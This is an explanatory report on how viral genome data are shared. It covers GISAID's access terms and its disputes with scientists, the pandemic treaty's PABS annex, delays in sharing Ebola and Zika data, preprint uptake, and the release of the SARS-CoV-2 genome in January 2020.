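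Three more rounds are due in January, February and March 2027. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms that governments still aim to put the annex to the World Health Assembly in May. Countries can sign and ratify the Pandemic Agreement only after the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chaired an independent review of the COVID-19 response, estimated in May 2026 that this could be two to three years away, according to The Straits Times' *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026). Until then, the PIP Framework's contracts cover pandemic influenza, but a government that shares another dangerous virus has no assurance that its people will get a vaccine in return.

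## GISAID, the database that protects credit by restricting reuse

GISAID, which began as the Global Initiative on Sharing Avian Influenza Data, has required its users to register since 2008, long before treaty negotiators began arguing about the idea. Anyone can see its sequences if they give their real name, agree to credit the laboratories behind the data, and promise not to pass the data to outsiders. Scientists have shared more coronavirus sequences through GISAID than through any other database. GISAID has stopped supplying data to several public websites that tracked new variants, and its critics and managers still disagree about why.

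### From a password to a contract

When H5N1 bird flu spread through Asia in 2004, scientists in the affected countries were reluctant to release its genetic code. They feared that richer laboratories in Europe and the United States would scoop them, according to the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante's *O magnata fantasma que guarda a história da Covid-19*. Fifteen laboratories did share sequences, but only with each other, in a password-protected database.

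Ilaria Capua, an Italian virologist, objected publicly. In 2006 she put her own H5N1 data in GenBank and urged others to do the same. She argued that most of her colleagues were paid to protect human and animal health, and that anyone who put publishing another paper first had their priorities wrong. But scientists who followed her example still risked being scooped.

Peter Bogner, a former Time Warner executive with no background in science, took an interest in Capua's campaign. As a compromise, he proposed a contract that would let anyone see the data if they accepted certain conditions. He led the drafting from December 2006 to May 2008, according to GISAID's *Database Access Agreement*. The contributors it lists include lawyers from the CDC and the US National Institutes of Health, and officials from the health ministries of Thailand and Indonesia.

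By October 2006, Indonesia had agreed to share its sequences through GISAID. A few months later, it stopped sending virus samples to WHO's laboratories. Its health minister considered GISAID's mechanism "fair and transparent", according to EncycloReader, a copy of Wikipedia. This suggests that her government objected to the terms of sharing more than to sharing itself, though earlier that year it had also chosen GenBank, which has no terms like GISAID's.

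The database opened in 2008. According to Scientific American's *Open-Access Flu Research Web Site Is Relaunched Amid Controversy*, by the 2009 swine flu pandemic both GISAID and the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, which had built the database, claimed to own it. GISAID relaunched the site and later changed "Avian" in its name to "All". A German non-profit association, Freunde von GISAID, operates the database.

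### What a user agrees to

The Database Access Agreement that GISAID (2011) adopted for influenza contains the main duties that GISAID's registration page still lists for new users of any of its databases.

Users must first identify themselves. GISAID's registration page warns that applying from a Gmail or similar address may cause significant delays. GISAID gives access to individuals, not institutions, so two colleagues in the same lab each need an account. It may share a user's name and employer with other users.

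Anyone who publishes an analysis must acknowledge both the laboratory that obtained the sample and the one that sequenced it. The two are often in different countries, for example when a hospital without a sequencing machine sends its samples abroad. Naming both partly addresses Indonesia's complaint about credit.

Users must also make "best efforts to collaborate" with the laboratory that obtained the sample and involve it in their research. The registration page has a milder version, which asks for collaboration where appropriate. Neither version gives the laboratory a veto or a fixed period in which only it may publish. The agreement explicitly allows users to publish their results if they acknowledge the source. If a user writes to the laboratory twice, gets no reply and publishes anyway, whether they have complied depends on what "best efforts" means.

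The strictest rule limits redistribution. Users may share data only with other registered users, and may not put the data in another database or publish them on another website without GISAID's authorisation. A scientist can therefore study the sequences freely but needs extra permission to build a public tool from them. Users also may not include any part of a sequence in a patent application.

Contributors to GISAID keep ownership of their data and can release the same sequence elsewhere. However, they give other users an irrevocable licence and accept that companies may use the data to develop vaccines, drugs and tests. GISAID's agreement requires no payment or vaccine in return. It offers scientists credit, but it would not have secured the vaccine supply that Indonesia demanded in 2007.

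A user who breaks any term loses access automatically. GISAID may also suspend access without warning, or end the agreement "for any or no reason" on 30 days' notice. A user can dispute these decisions through arbitration in Germany under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce. Arbitration is little help to a scientist who needs this week's sequences, and the agreement provides no quicker appeal.

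### One sequence, two databases

Suppose a laboratory in Accra finds unusual mutations in a coronavirus sample and uploads the sequence to GenBank. GenBank's European and Japanese partners copy it. A student in Lima downloads it anonymously, a company uses it to check whether its test still detects the virus, and a website adds it to a family tree of the virus that updates overnight. All of them can republish the sequence. Most scientists would probably credit the laboratory, but no contract obliges them to, and the laboratory may never learn who used its work.

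If the laboratory chooses GISAID instead, the student and the company's scientists must register before they can download the sequence, but they can still use it for the same research. If the student publishes a paper, she must acknowledge the Accra laboratory and try to involve it. She can cite the sequence's accession number but not print the sequence. The website needs GISAID's permission, which GISAID can later withdraw. The laboratory has a better claim to credit, but fewer people can build on its data.

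Open databases have a practical advantage: people can correct others' data and share the result. *Addressing pandemic wide systematic errors in the SARS-CoV-2 phylogeny* (2026) describes how a team used all suitable public coronavirus data up to June 2024, reassembled the genomes with a single method, and published a tree of 4,471,579 samples for anyone to view. A registered GISAID user could do similar work on its sequences but could not share the corrected genomes with people outside GISAID.

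### Did the terms attract contributors?

GISAID held more than 450,000 coronavirus genomes in January 2021, when WHO's chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, called it a "game-changer", according to UCSC Genomics Institute's *Scientists call for fully open sharing of coronavirus genome data*. By 31 January 2026, the collection had grown to 17.6 million genomes from 222 countries and territories. GISAID (2026) claims that the average country shares 90% of its sequences only there.

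That average gives every country equal weight, so Jersey, with one sequence, counts as much as the United States, with 5.4 million. The United States and Britain together supplied about half of the total. If those two had also put all their sequences in GenBank, and no other country had put any there, half of all sequences would be open, but the average country would still share 99% exclusively through GISAID. The real share of sequences available only through GISAID is almost certainly below 90%. The 4.5 million samples in the corrected tree equal about a quarter of GISAID's total, so if most of them are also in GISAID, no more than about three-quarters of its sequences can be exclusive.

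The figure also doesn't prove that laboratories chose GISAID for its terms. Many already used it for influenza. Once it held most coronavirus sequences, a laboratory that wanted to compare its own with the rest had to register anyway, and uploading to a second database meant extra work. A ministry may also have told its laboratories where to upload. A researcher could separate these reasons only by asking the laboratories or by finding a case in which GISAID changed its terms and nothing else changed.

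There is some evidence that credit mattered. Malik Peiris, whose team in Hong Kong grew the SARS virus in 2003, said the duty to acknowledge contributors had been important during the pandemic, especially for researchers in developing countries. He gave the example of the South African team that reported Omicron, which shared its sequences immediately and still published major papers on them, according to South China Morning Post's *Global virus database GISAID pledges clarity on operations*. But Peiris also said the team had shared the sequences in other ways, so it might have shared them immediately even without GISAID's contract.

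### Complaints about access in 2021

On 29 January 2021, Rolf Apweiler and other scientists published a letter urging researchers to post sequences where anyone could reshare them. They argued that GISAID's ban on resharing slowed work on new variants. Apweiler was co-director of the European Bioinformatics Institute, which hosts an open database.

Other scientists complained about how GISAID treated people who had accepted its rules. Angie Hinrichs, a software developer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, wanted to display mutations on the university's genome browser, an online map of the virus's genetic code. In December 2020 she applied for a data feed, an automatic supply of all the sequences. Instead she lost access to two convenient files and had to download sequences 10,000 at a time, then open each one to see most of its metadata, according to Wadman (2021), in *Critics decry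 access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences*. She emailed repeatedly but did not get the files back, and her family trees of the virus fell behind.

A dozen scientists told Wadman about unexplained interruptions, an opaque process for gaining access, and angry phone calls or legal letters when GISAID thought they had broken the rules on resharing. Many would not give their names because they feared losing access. Their anonymity makes the accounts harder to check, but widespread fear of losing access would itself be a problem for a database that thousands of scientists depended on.

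GISAID's defence is that a data feed is a privilege. In later disputes it has said that it can refuse or withdraw a custom feed, whereas every registered user gets ordinary access on the same terms. The distinction is real, and the agreement does not entitle users to a feed. But Hinrichs could not keep up without one. Downloading 700,000 genomes in batches of 10,000 would take 70 downloads, before she looked up any metadata.

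### The Wuhan market data

In early 2023, scientists affiliated with China's disease control agency uploaded to GISAID genetic data from samples taken in January 2020 at the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan, where officials had found many of the first COVID-19 cases. Florence Débarre, an evolutionary biologist in France, noticed the data, and she and colleagues in several countries downloaded them. The Chinese team soon removed the data.

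According to The Hindu, Débarre's group found genetic material from raccoon dogs together with coronavirus, but no human material, in samples from one part of the market. This supported the idea that infected animals had brought the virus there, although it cannot prove that any particular raccoon dog was infected. In an analysis of the samples published without peer review in 2022, the Chinese team had concluded that infected people brought the virus into the market.

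Débarre's group informed WHO, which later confirmed that it learned of the data on 12 March, according to Science Chronicle (2025). *The Atlantic* reported the findings on 16 March. On 21 March GISAID publicly accused the group of breaking its terms. It said the analysts had released their report knowing that the Chinese team's own paper was under review, and had not made best efforts to collaborate. Some of the group then found they had lost access to GISAID. The next day one of them said they had sent GISAID proof of their attempts to work with the Chinese team and it had restored their access.

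GISAID had some reason to act. If contributors believed others could announce results from their data first, some would stop uploading, and the Chinese agency's cooperation was hard to replace. François Balloux, a geneticist at University College London, suggested that GISAID had worked hard to win the agency's trust. The analysts replied that they had tried to collaborate. They also wrote in their report that they did not plan to submit a competing paper, as Kopp and Corin note in an article for a campaign group. One of the analysts, Angela Rasmussen, argued that they had an ethical duty to share evidence about the pandemic's origin that others had withheld for at least a year.

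On the published wording, the analysts have the better case. The 2011 text does not require users to wait for a contributor's paper, and it gives them an irrevocable license to use data obtained under its terms. Whether the analysts had made best efforts depended on their correspondence, and GISAID restored access soon after seeing it. GISAID could have asked for the correspondence before cutting off access. In a statement on 13 April 2023, GISAID said that it halts access only in rare cases, when it cannot mitigate a breach and cannot reach the people concerned. That explanation fits poorly with this dispute, which the analysts' messages resolved in about a day.

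### *Science* investigates

On 19 April 2023 *Science* published an investigation of GISAID by Martin Enserink and Jon Cohen, who had spoken to more than 70 people. They described scientists who temporarily lost access to data after criticising GISAID or disagreeing with it. A team at Scripps Research had published a paper disputing GISAID's claim that it was the first to release the new coronavirus's genome. On the day the paper came out, Steven Meyers, a GISAID representative, wrote "I warned you" to a researcher who worked with the team. The team then lost its data feed for about a week. GISAID told the researcher that a technical problem had caused the interruption.

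The journalists also questioned whether Meyers existed. None of the virologists they spoke to, including members of GISAID's scientific advisory board, remembered meeting him. Jeremy Kamil, a virologist at Louisiana State University, noticed that emails he sent to Meyers sometimes got replies from Bogner's account, and thought Meyers and Bogner had the same voice. Bogner denied that Kamil had been talking to him. GISAID's media office said questions about pseudonyms "border on the ridiculous".

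GISAID told the South China Morning Post that it had never retaliated against anyone, and that most temporary suspensions followed breaches such as reposting its data elsewhere. The interruption at Scripps could have been a coincidence, but the message sent the same day gave the team good reason to doubt that. An outside reviewer with access to the server logs could have checked whether the interruption was deliberate.

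GISAID did accept some criticism. In its statement of 13 April, it had already conceded that its governance had not kept pace with its growth to more than 50 staff in 18 countries. In May it said a fair appeals process was "a top priority". Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University, said scientists should be able to criticise a database without fearing retaliation, and suggested that WHO or a respected public-private partnership might govern an open alternative.

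### The end of the data feeds

Trevor Bedford, a co-founder of Nextstrain, began receiving a coronavirus data feed from GISAID on 30 January 2020. On 1 October 2025, GISAID emailed him that it would end the feed. According to *Individual Four redacted correspondence 20 Jan 2026*, a set of emails GISAID later published, its reasons were that its resources were limited and that few people used the regional data packages Nextstrain prepared for download inside GISAID. In seven months, 79 users had downloaded them 88 times.

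Bedford and Neher (2025), in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses*, replied that GISAID was counting the wrong thing, because the feed's main purpose was to update Nextstrain's public website and the packages were a by-product added later. In a fact check published with the article, they reported that more than 36,000 people had visited the relevant pages in the same seven months. The dates support their account, since the feed began in January 2020 and the packages in May.

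GISAID offered to run Nextstrain's software and send back the finished trees. Bedford and Neher objected that they revised their methods continuously and wanted to keep their own analyses clearly separate from anyone else's. But the published emails include one from 27 October accepting the offer, ten days before the article said that the proposal was not "viable or desirable". The article did allow for GISAID publishing the trees on its own page. GISAID says that Nextstrain never followed up.

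GISAID had also raised a more serious complaint by then, telling Bedford on 16 October that he had used the feed for other trees and dashboards without permission. He and Neher answered that their emails from May 2020 had openly described several regional trees. They admitted one earlier breach, in March 2020, when Bedford misunderstood the rules and posted metadata publicly. He removed the metadata when GISAID objected. If the 16 October complaint was correct, GISAID had good grounds under the agreement to end the feed, but in its first email it had given only low use and limited resources as reasons.

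On 20 January 2026 GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints* (2026) gave reasons for ending four feeds, including Bedford's. Two of the other cases seem stronger from GISAID's side:

- **A shared password.** GISAID had put distinctive marks in the feed of an evolutionary biologist. It found the marked data in the hands of people without accounts, and its logs showed that users in many places had opened the feed. GISAID's *Individual One redacted correspondence 20 Jan 2026* includes its allegation that another university laboratory had his password and called it "our credentials". GISAID had stopped the feed about a year before it sent this letter, without notice.
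- **An open back door.** The developer of CoV-Spectrum, a website for tracking variants, had promised in 2021 to show only aggregate data. GISAID's *Individual Three redacted correspondence 20 Jan 2026* alleges that anyone with a publicly available key could query the underlying database, retrieve the mutations and metadata of over 17 million genomes, and reconstruct the original sequences. CoV-Spectrum had denied that users could ever download sequencing data in bulk.

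GISAID and CoV-Spectrum may have meant different things by "bulk", since a website can have no bulk download and still let a program collect everything piece by piece. A neutral expert could probably have tested this within days. Instead, CoV-Spectrum's updates froze for most of October, and GISAID sent its formal letter on 14 December.

The remaining case concerned a dashboard, apparently outbreak.info. GISAID said the dashboard had gone without updates for long periods while its developer kept using the feed. The developer appealed, and GISAID's Compliance Board upheld the decision. GISAID therefore had some form of appeal, although it did not explain in its statement who sits on the board or whether the board could have overruled management.

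In *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds*, Bedford and Neher (February 2026) announced a reply written with members of outbreak.info, CoV-Spectrum and COG-UK, Britain's coronavirus sequencing consortium. They accused GISAID of rewriting the history of Nextstrain's feed and said they no longer expected the feed to return.

Nextstrain's coronavirus tree based on GISAID data stopped updating on 1 October 2025. Its other coronavirus tree, which uses data from GenBank and its partners, still updates weekly but has gaps because many countries submit mainly to GISAID. Scientists with ordinary GISAID accounts could still study the newer sequences, but the public had lost some of its most convenient ways to follow them. Mike Honey, an independent analyst, kept publishing weekly charts from GISAID data, and people used them in place of CoV-Spectrum during the October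 freeze, according to Honey (2025), in *GitHub Sponsors Newsletter*. *Nextstrain virus-tracking platform moves into new phase* (Richards, 2026) reports that Nextstrain has continued with new money from the Gates Foundation.

### Is restricted access the problem?

Restricted access makes extra work for developers even when the operator is fair. A developer who uses GenBank can copy the sequences and build a website without asking anyone. Under GISAID's rules, the same developer needs permission, which somebody has to grant, monitor and renew. Hinrichs would have faced this extra work however polite the staff were, and an appeals panel could not have helped her unless the rules gave users some right to a feed.

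Still, most of the damage in these disputes came from how GISAID used its discretion. It supplied Nextstrain with data for more than five years while banning redistribution, so public tools were possible under the ban. The market analysts lost access before anyone had settled whether they had broken the rules. GISAID writes the rules, investigates breaches and imposes the penalty, and a scientist who disagrees has little recourse except a German arbitration tribunal or the press.

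An independent appeals panel would not always side with the scientists. It might well have ended the feed with the shared password, since contributors had uploaded their data on the promise that only registered people would see them. But it could also have required GISAID to give notice, explain the alleged breach and keep data flowing while the panel heard the case, unless there was a real risk of a leak. GISAID would lose some freedom to act quickly and would have to pay for the panel. These seem modest burdens for a database that holds the only copies other scientists can reach of many countries' sequences.

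GISAID could also publish rules for feeds. Bedford and Neher asked how an outside website could apply for one, and GISAID did not answer.

### Keeping credit with less control

Peiris suggested making the restrictions temporary. GISAID would hold new sequences while the contributors wrote their papers, then release them to open databases such as GenBank. This would protect credit while the risk of being scooped is greatest and let others build on the data afterwards. GISAID rejected the idea, saying it had no plan to transfer data because contributors should decide when to release them. Contributors can already do that, but many have no reason to spend time on it, so releasing data automatically by default would probably open far more of it than leaving the choice to each laboratory.

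Pathoplexus, a database run by scientists, uses a time limit of this kind. A laboratory can make a sequence open at once or restrict its use in publications for up to a year. Restricted sequences are visible during that time and become open when it ends. The platform runs on free software called Loculus, and its code and governance documents are public, so another group could set up a similar database if Pathoplexus closed or its managers behaved badly.

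Think Global Health calls Pathoplexus an exciting alternative but notes that it is growing slowly and needs money. Pathoplexus has also postponed any decision on adapting its software to the treaty's system for sharing pathogens and benefits. The delay is understandable while governments are still negotiating, but a health ministry that wants vaccines in return for its sequences cannot yet know whether Pathoplexus would help it get them.

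GenBank and its partners are much larger and have reliable public funding for now, but they give contributors little control. Think Global Health criticises them for allowing anonymous downloads and warns that a government could cut a database's budget or block access during a political dispute. It proposes a database supervised by WHO, with identified users and guaranteed access for automated tools such as Nextstrain. The proposal is based partly on its writers' own principles, so they are not neutral judges of it. WHO supervision might reassure governments that distrust a private operator, but WHO has shown little interest in running such a database and has since lost its largest funder.

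Any replacement would also have to compete with GISAID's size. A laboratory that uploads only to a small database gets a fair contract, but it has few other sequences to compare its own with, and its work may attract less notice. Laboratories can reduce that problem by uploading to both GISAID and an open database, which GISAID's agreement already allows.

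## Ebola and Zika, and why researchers held data back

GISAID based its contract on the assumption that scientists hold data back because they fear losing credit for it. Journals and research funders acted on much the same assumption after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016, which killed more than 11,000 people. They promised that sharing results early would not stop a scientist from publishing them later. This removed a real worry, but much of the delay in sharing data in West Africa had other causes.

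### Ninety-nine genomes, then a gap

In April 2014 an international group released three Ebola genomes from patients in Guinea. Two months later a team led by Pardis Sabeti at the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, sequenced samples from the government hospital in Kenema, Sierra Leone. Science in the Classroom's *Ebola outbreak traced to the funeral of traditional healer* reproduces the team's paper, which describes 99 genomes from 78 patients, more than 70% of the people diagnosed with Ebola in Sierra Leone from late May to mid-June. Five co-authors died of the disease before the paper appeared.

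The team put the sequences in GenBank as soon as it had them and published the paper in *Science* on 28 August. The genomes showed that the virus had arrived from Guinea and was spreading from person to person, with no sign of further jumps from animals. The sequences also did not fully match the probes in four existing PCR tests, so those tests might miss some patients.

Early release does not seem to have hurt the team. Yozwiak, Schaffner and Sabeti wrote in *Nature* in 2015 that drug and vaccine developers had contacted them and a leading evolutionary virologist had helped them date the strain's origin. But their laboratory was a well-equipped American one that could publish within about two months. A laboratory that needs a year to write its paper takes a bigger risk when it posts its data.

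For the next three months, no laboratory made a new Ebola sequence public. By early November the epidemic had infected more than 13,000 people.

### Samples that nobody had sequenced

Yozwiak and colleagues suspected that other laboratories were withholding sequences, since thousands of samples had gone into researchers' freezers around the world. But Vogel reported in *Delays hinder Ebola genomics* (*Science* news, November 2014) that many of those samples had not been sequenced. The Bernhard Nocht Institute in Hamburg was storing nearly 3,000 samples from Guinea, which the Guinean government still owned. The institute had sequenced none of them because its staff were busy supporting diagnostic laboratories in the affected countries.

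Other groups could not get samples. Health ministries overwhelmed by the epidemic were slow to approve exports. Sabeti's team, which intended to share its data, waited until about the end of October for its next batch from Sierra Leone. Poor records caused further delay, because staff had to match samples to missing details such as where the patient lived.

The CDC had announced in August that it had sequenced viruses from patients treated in the United States, but by November the sequences were still not in a public database. These infections came from Liberia, which had no public sequences. Andrew Rambaut, an evolutionary biologist in Edinburgh, told Vogel that even one Liberian sequence would be interesting and potentially useful. A CDC scientist replied that the agency had shared the data with "the public health community" and was working on a public submission. Neither man attributed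 the delay to competition for credit.

GloPID-R's *Data Sharing during the West Africa Ebola Public Health Emergency* (2018) contains better evidence of that competition. The study was commissioned by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, and based on 26 interviews. One interviewee said that sequencing groups would share their work only with Rambaut, for review. A researcher at a government health authority had encountered refusals to share data because of concerns about credit, but could not think of a way to measure how common they were.

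Interviewees also described restrictive contracts. One company researcher in Sierra Leone could give laboratory data only to a particular hospital administrator. Under an agreement between the CDC and a logistics organisation, a programme officer decided whether to share data, and a new officer with different views arrived every four weeks. Patient confidentiality was the barrier interviewees cited most consistently. Ebola survivors faced discrimination, and many patients had been too ill to consent to research.

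These reasons are hard to separate, because a scientist who fears being scooped can cite a contract or a patient's privacy instead. GloPID-R notes that organisations may sometimes have used their agreements as a pretext for refusing to share lists of patients' contacts. The interviews therefore show that credit mattered to some researchers, but not how much of the three-month gap it caused.

Researchers also feared that a journal would reject results they had already posted, because the work was no longer new. Journals were slow, too, although they did not account for most of the wait. For published Ebola drug and vaccine trials, the median time was 297 days from the end of a trial to submission and 178 days from submission to publication. The first figure runs until submission to the journal that eventually published the paper, so it may include months lost to rejections elsewhere.

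### What journals and funders promised

In September 2015, WHO brought together scientists, journal editors, companies, funders and officials from more than 20 countries in Geneva. According to *Developing Global Norms for Sharing Data and Results during Public Health Emergencies* (Modjarrad, Moorthy and colleagues, 2016), the meeting led WHO to call for sharing before publication to become the norm, and participants agreed that anyone who refused should have to explain why. Editors of leading medical journals said that early disclosure would not count against a later paper.

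Modjarrad and colleagues, who worked for WHO, call the fear of rejection a "misperception", and for some journals it was. In a February 2016 editorial, *Nature* repeated an existing policy that its journals would still consider work already posted in public. The editorial could still help, because scientists who did not know about the policy would act as if it did not exist.

The pledge became more formal on 10 February 2016, during the Zika epidemic in the Americas. Zika is usually mild, but doctors in Brazil had linked it to babies born with abnormally small heads. More than 30 journals, funders and research bodies signed Wellcome's *Statement on data sharing in public health emergencies*. The journals made their Zika papers free to read and promised that posting data or a preprint, a manuscript released before peer review, would not stop them from publishing the final paper. The funders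 promised to make researchers set up ways to share checked data quickly. A funder can enforce this by withholding money, but the statement set no deadline or penalty.

*Data sharing in public health emergencies* (Dye, Bartolomeos and colleagues, 2016) reports that the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors gave a similar assurance, but only for emergencies declared by WHO. WHO declared the Ebola emergency in August 2014, so the assurance would not have covered Sabeti's release that June.

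None of these promises protected scientists from competitors. Suppose a laboratory posts 50 genomes in June and another group publishes an analysis of them in July. A journal that signed the statement has agreed not to reject the laboratory's own paper on the grounds that the data were already public, but it can still reject the paper because the other group reported the main finding first.

Yozwiak and colleagues had proposed a remedy for this in 2015, in which a laboratory would release its data at once and announce which questions it planned to study, and other scientists and journals would leave those questions to it for perhaps six months. The idea came from the Human Genome Project, whose leading laboratories agreed in 1996 to release long stretches of sequence within 24 hours but kept the right to publish first on their complete data. That arrangement had worked in a small, stable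 group, whereas an outbreak brings together people who may never have met. The Zika statement reserved nothing for the scientists who produced the data. A year later, *Progress in promoting data sharing in public health emergencies* (Littler, Boon and colleagues, 2017) still listed the lack of a clear way to credit data providers as an obstacle to sharing.

### How many papers came out early

Johansson, Reich and colleagues (2018), in *Preprints*, searched five public repositories for manuscripts on Ebola and Zika. They found 75 on Ebola, posted between May 2014 and January 2016, and 174 on Zika, posted between November 2015 and August 2017. They matched these with the 1,641 Ebola and 2,187 Zika articles that journals published over the same periods.

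| | Ebola | Zika |
|---|---|---|
| Preprints found | 75 | 174 |
| Preprints matched to a journal article | 45 | 84 |
| Share of journal articles with an earlier preprint | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| Matched preprints containing original data | 7% | 46% |

Half of the few papers posted as preprints appeared about 150 days or more before their journal versions. The other 96% of articles might have gained less time, since authors who expected quick publication had less reason to post a preprint.

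The increase from 2.7% to 3.8% is small enough that chance could explain it. The change in content is more notable. Based on the percentages, only about three of the Ebola preprints contained original data, compared with about 39 of the Zika preprints. The rest mostly offered new analyses, so posting them gave competitors no data to use against the researchers.

The 2016 statement does not fully explain the Zika figures. Preprints were becoming popular throughout biology, and submissions containing the word "outbreak" to bioRxiv, the largest repository in the study, rose from 24 in 2014 to 232 in 2016. In journals from publishers that signed the statement, 7.8% of articles had preprints, compared with 1.7% in other journals, but the signatories' journals had a higher share even before signing. Johansson and colleagues reasonably conclude that supportive journal policies help. They also say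 that most scientists did not know they could post preprints or feared losing a publication, but they had not surveyed any scientists.

The most influential papers may have come out early more often than others. Perkins (2019), in *Letter to the editor*, checked 16 papers that a review had identified as important in four epidemics and found that five had appeared as preprints, 111 to 222 days before journal publication. Sixteen papers chosen by one group of reviewers are too few to settle the matter.

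### Preprints and pledges during COVID-19

When the new coronavirus appeared, many of the same organisations renewed their promises in FNR's *Sharing research data and findings relevant to the novel coronavirus (nCoV) outbreak*. This time scientists used preprints heavily. By the end of April 2020 they had posted 6,710, about 35% of everything published on COVID-19, according to *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research*. By October the number of preprints had passed 30,000, and their share had fallen to about 25%.

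Yet *Enabling preprint discovery, evaluation, and analysis with Europe PMC* reports that only about 2% to 7% of COVID-19 journal articles from 2020 to 2023 had an earlier preprint. Many preprints never become articles, but that probably explains only part of the difference. Johansson's team matched about half of its preprints to articles, and at that rate roughly one COVID-19 article in six would have had a preprint by October 2020. Either far fewer COVID-19 preprints reached a journal, or the later count missed some matches. On the low estimate, most authors still waited for journal publication four years after the Zika statement.

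Researchers running clinical trials changed even less. *Promotion of data sharing needs more than an emergency* looked at whether they stated in public registries that they planned to share individual patients' data. At the start of the three most recent international emergencies, such plans became no more common for the outbreak disease than for other diseases. Stating a plan takes little effort, so the lack of change is discouraging. The study suggests that an emergency makes data more valuable to the scientists who hold them, giving them more reason to keep the data to themselves.

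### From the swab to the database

Sequences reached the public faster during the pandemic than before it. *Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy* reports a median delay of 74 days between taking an influenza sample in 2019 and submitting its sequence to GISAID. *Geographical and temporal distribution of SARS-CoV-2 clades in the WHO European Region* reports a median delay of 40 days for coronavirus samples from Europe in the first half of 2020.

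The European figure understates the delay because it covers only sequences that were public by 10 July 2020. The median omits, for example, the nine-month delay of a sample taken in March and uploaded as a sequence in December. *Evaluating Data Sharing of SARS-CoV-2 Genomes for Molecular Epidemiology*, a later retrospective study, found average delays of more than 100 days on every continent in the first year, falling below 100 days in 2021.

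The delay was longer in poorer countries. *Determining Gaps in Publicly Shared SARS-CoV-2 Genomic Surveillance Data* (Ohlsen, Hawksworth and colleagues, 2022) analysed 9.1 million sequences from GISAID and GenBank. For samples taken in 2021, the median delay was 20 days in high-income countries and 98 days in low-income ones. Britain's was 10 days.

Some of this time passed before laboratories had a sequence to share. The databases record the dates of sampling and submission, but not the date the laboratory had its result. When WHO declared Omicron a variant of concern on 26 November 2021, laboratories had submitted 76 of the 1,365 Omicron sequences they eventually shared from samples taken before that date. Those samples were less than three weeks old, so many had probably not yet been sequenced.

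*Implementation of genomic surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 in the Caribbean* measured delays in processing samples separately from delays in sharing sequences. The laboratory processed 82% of samples within two weeks of receiving them and usually reported the result to local health officials within another week. But about two-thirds of the sequences reached GISAID more than three weeks after the laboratory had generated them. The figures do not show whether the laboratory was protecting a paper, needed permission or lacked staff to upload the sequences.

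Washington State cut its delays by organising the work better. In 2020 the monthly median delay ranged from 23 to 98 days. After the state set up a regular sequencing programme in March 2021, the median fell to 15 days by December, according to *Sentinel Surveillance System Implementation and Evaluation for SARS-CoV-2 Genomic Data*. The journals' promises were the same in both years, so they cannot explain the improvement.

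### Scientists left out of the papers

Journals can decide whether posted work still counts as new, and they could agree to respect a laboratory's claim to publish first. They have much less influence over who gets to analyse the data. According to *Publications in PubMed on Ebola and the 2014 outbreak*, scientists in Sierra Leone, Liberia and Guinea together published about ten Ebola papers with abstracts in 2014. *Authorship trends in infectious diseases society of America affiliated journal articles* examined research from low-income countries in three journals and found that local scientists made up a smaller share of authors on Ebola papers than on papers about any other topic.

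Foreign teams did not necessarily exclude local researchers. Liberia published only 14 biomedical papers in 2014, so it had few researchers to include, and many doctors in the region were treating patients. But immediate open release can make the imbalance between foreign and local researchers worse. A university in Europe can start analysing a sequence the same evening, while the hospital that took the sample may have nobody free. GISAID's contract at least requires users to credit that hospital's laboratory, whereas the Zika statement did not mention credit.

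West African governments reacted much as Indonesia had. Thousands of samples left the region during the epidemic, and foreign laboratories shared little of the resulting research. Guinea and Sierra Leone then tightened their rules on access to samples. Aid agencies, WHO staff and biomedical researchers told GloPID-R that getting samples legally had become a major obstacle to necessary research. The new rules therefore also slow scientists who would have shared their results.

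At WHO's 2015 meeting, participants also worried that shared data would lead to products the affected countries could not afford. They proposed training in data analysis and standard agreements on how others could use the data and who would get credit. Such an agreement might have reassured Guinea's government before its samples left the country, but a journal could not have written one, and journals cannot set vaccine prices.

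Sequencing closer to the patient avoids some of these disputes. "If we can't get the samples here, we will get the sequencers there," Sabeti told Vogel in 2014. By early 2016 scientists could read a whole viral genome in the field within 24 hours on a portable machine, according to *Nature*. Laboratories in the DRC and Uganda did their own sequencing in the 2026 Ebola epidemic. Local sequencing removes the need for an export permit and gives local scientists the first look at the data, but they still need time and training to write the paper.

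## The release of the SARS-CoV-2 genome in January 2020

By 5 January 2020, at least six laboratories in China had sequenced most or all of the genome of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. No sequence was public until 11 January, when Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, let an Australian colleague post his team's on an open website. Three state laboratories released theirs the next day. The Chinese laboratories had finished sequencing within days, but the National Health Commission, China's top health authority, had banned them from publishing without permission. In West Africa, by contrast, many Ebola samples had waited in freezers because nobody had time to sequence them.

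### Six laboratories with a genome

On 24 December 2019, doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital took fluid from the lungs of a 65-year-old man who made deliveries at the Huanan seafood market. They sent it to Vision Medicals, a genomics company in Guangzhou. By 27 December the company had most of the genome of a virus that closely resembled the SARS virus. Its staff telephoned the hospital to say it was a new coronavirus but sent no written result, according to *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caixin. Global Voices' *China censors report of how authorities hid COVID-19 genome sequence test result* (2020) reports that the investigation quickly disappeared from the Chinese internet, though readers had saved copies.

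Vision Medicals shared its data with the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, a state institution in Beijing. On 28 December Lili Ren, a virologist at one of the academy's institutes, submitted a nearly complete genome to GenBank. Like Vision Medicals' patient, hers was a 65-year-old market worker who had given a sample on 24 December, so they were almost certainly the same man. BGI, a much larger genomics company, had sequenced the virus from another patient by 29 December.

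Shi Zhengli's team at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had the full genome by 2 January, and China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) had it by 3 January. Kang (2021), in *China Confronts COVID-19*, a collection of Associated Press investigations, takes these dates from a notice on the institute's website and internal data. Zhang received his sample at about 1.30 p.m. on 3 January and had a complete genome by 2 a.m. on 5 January.

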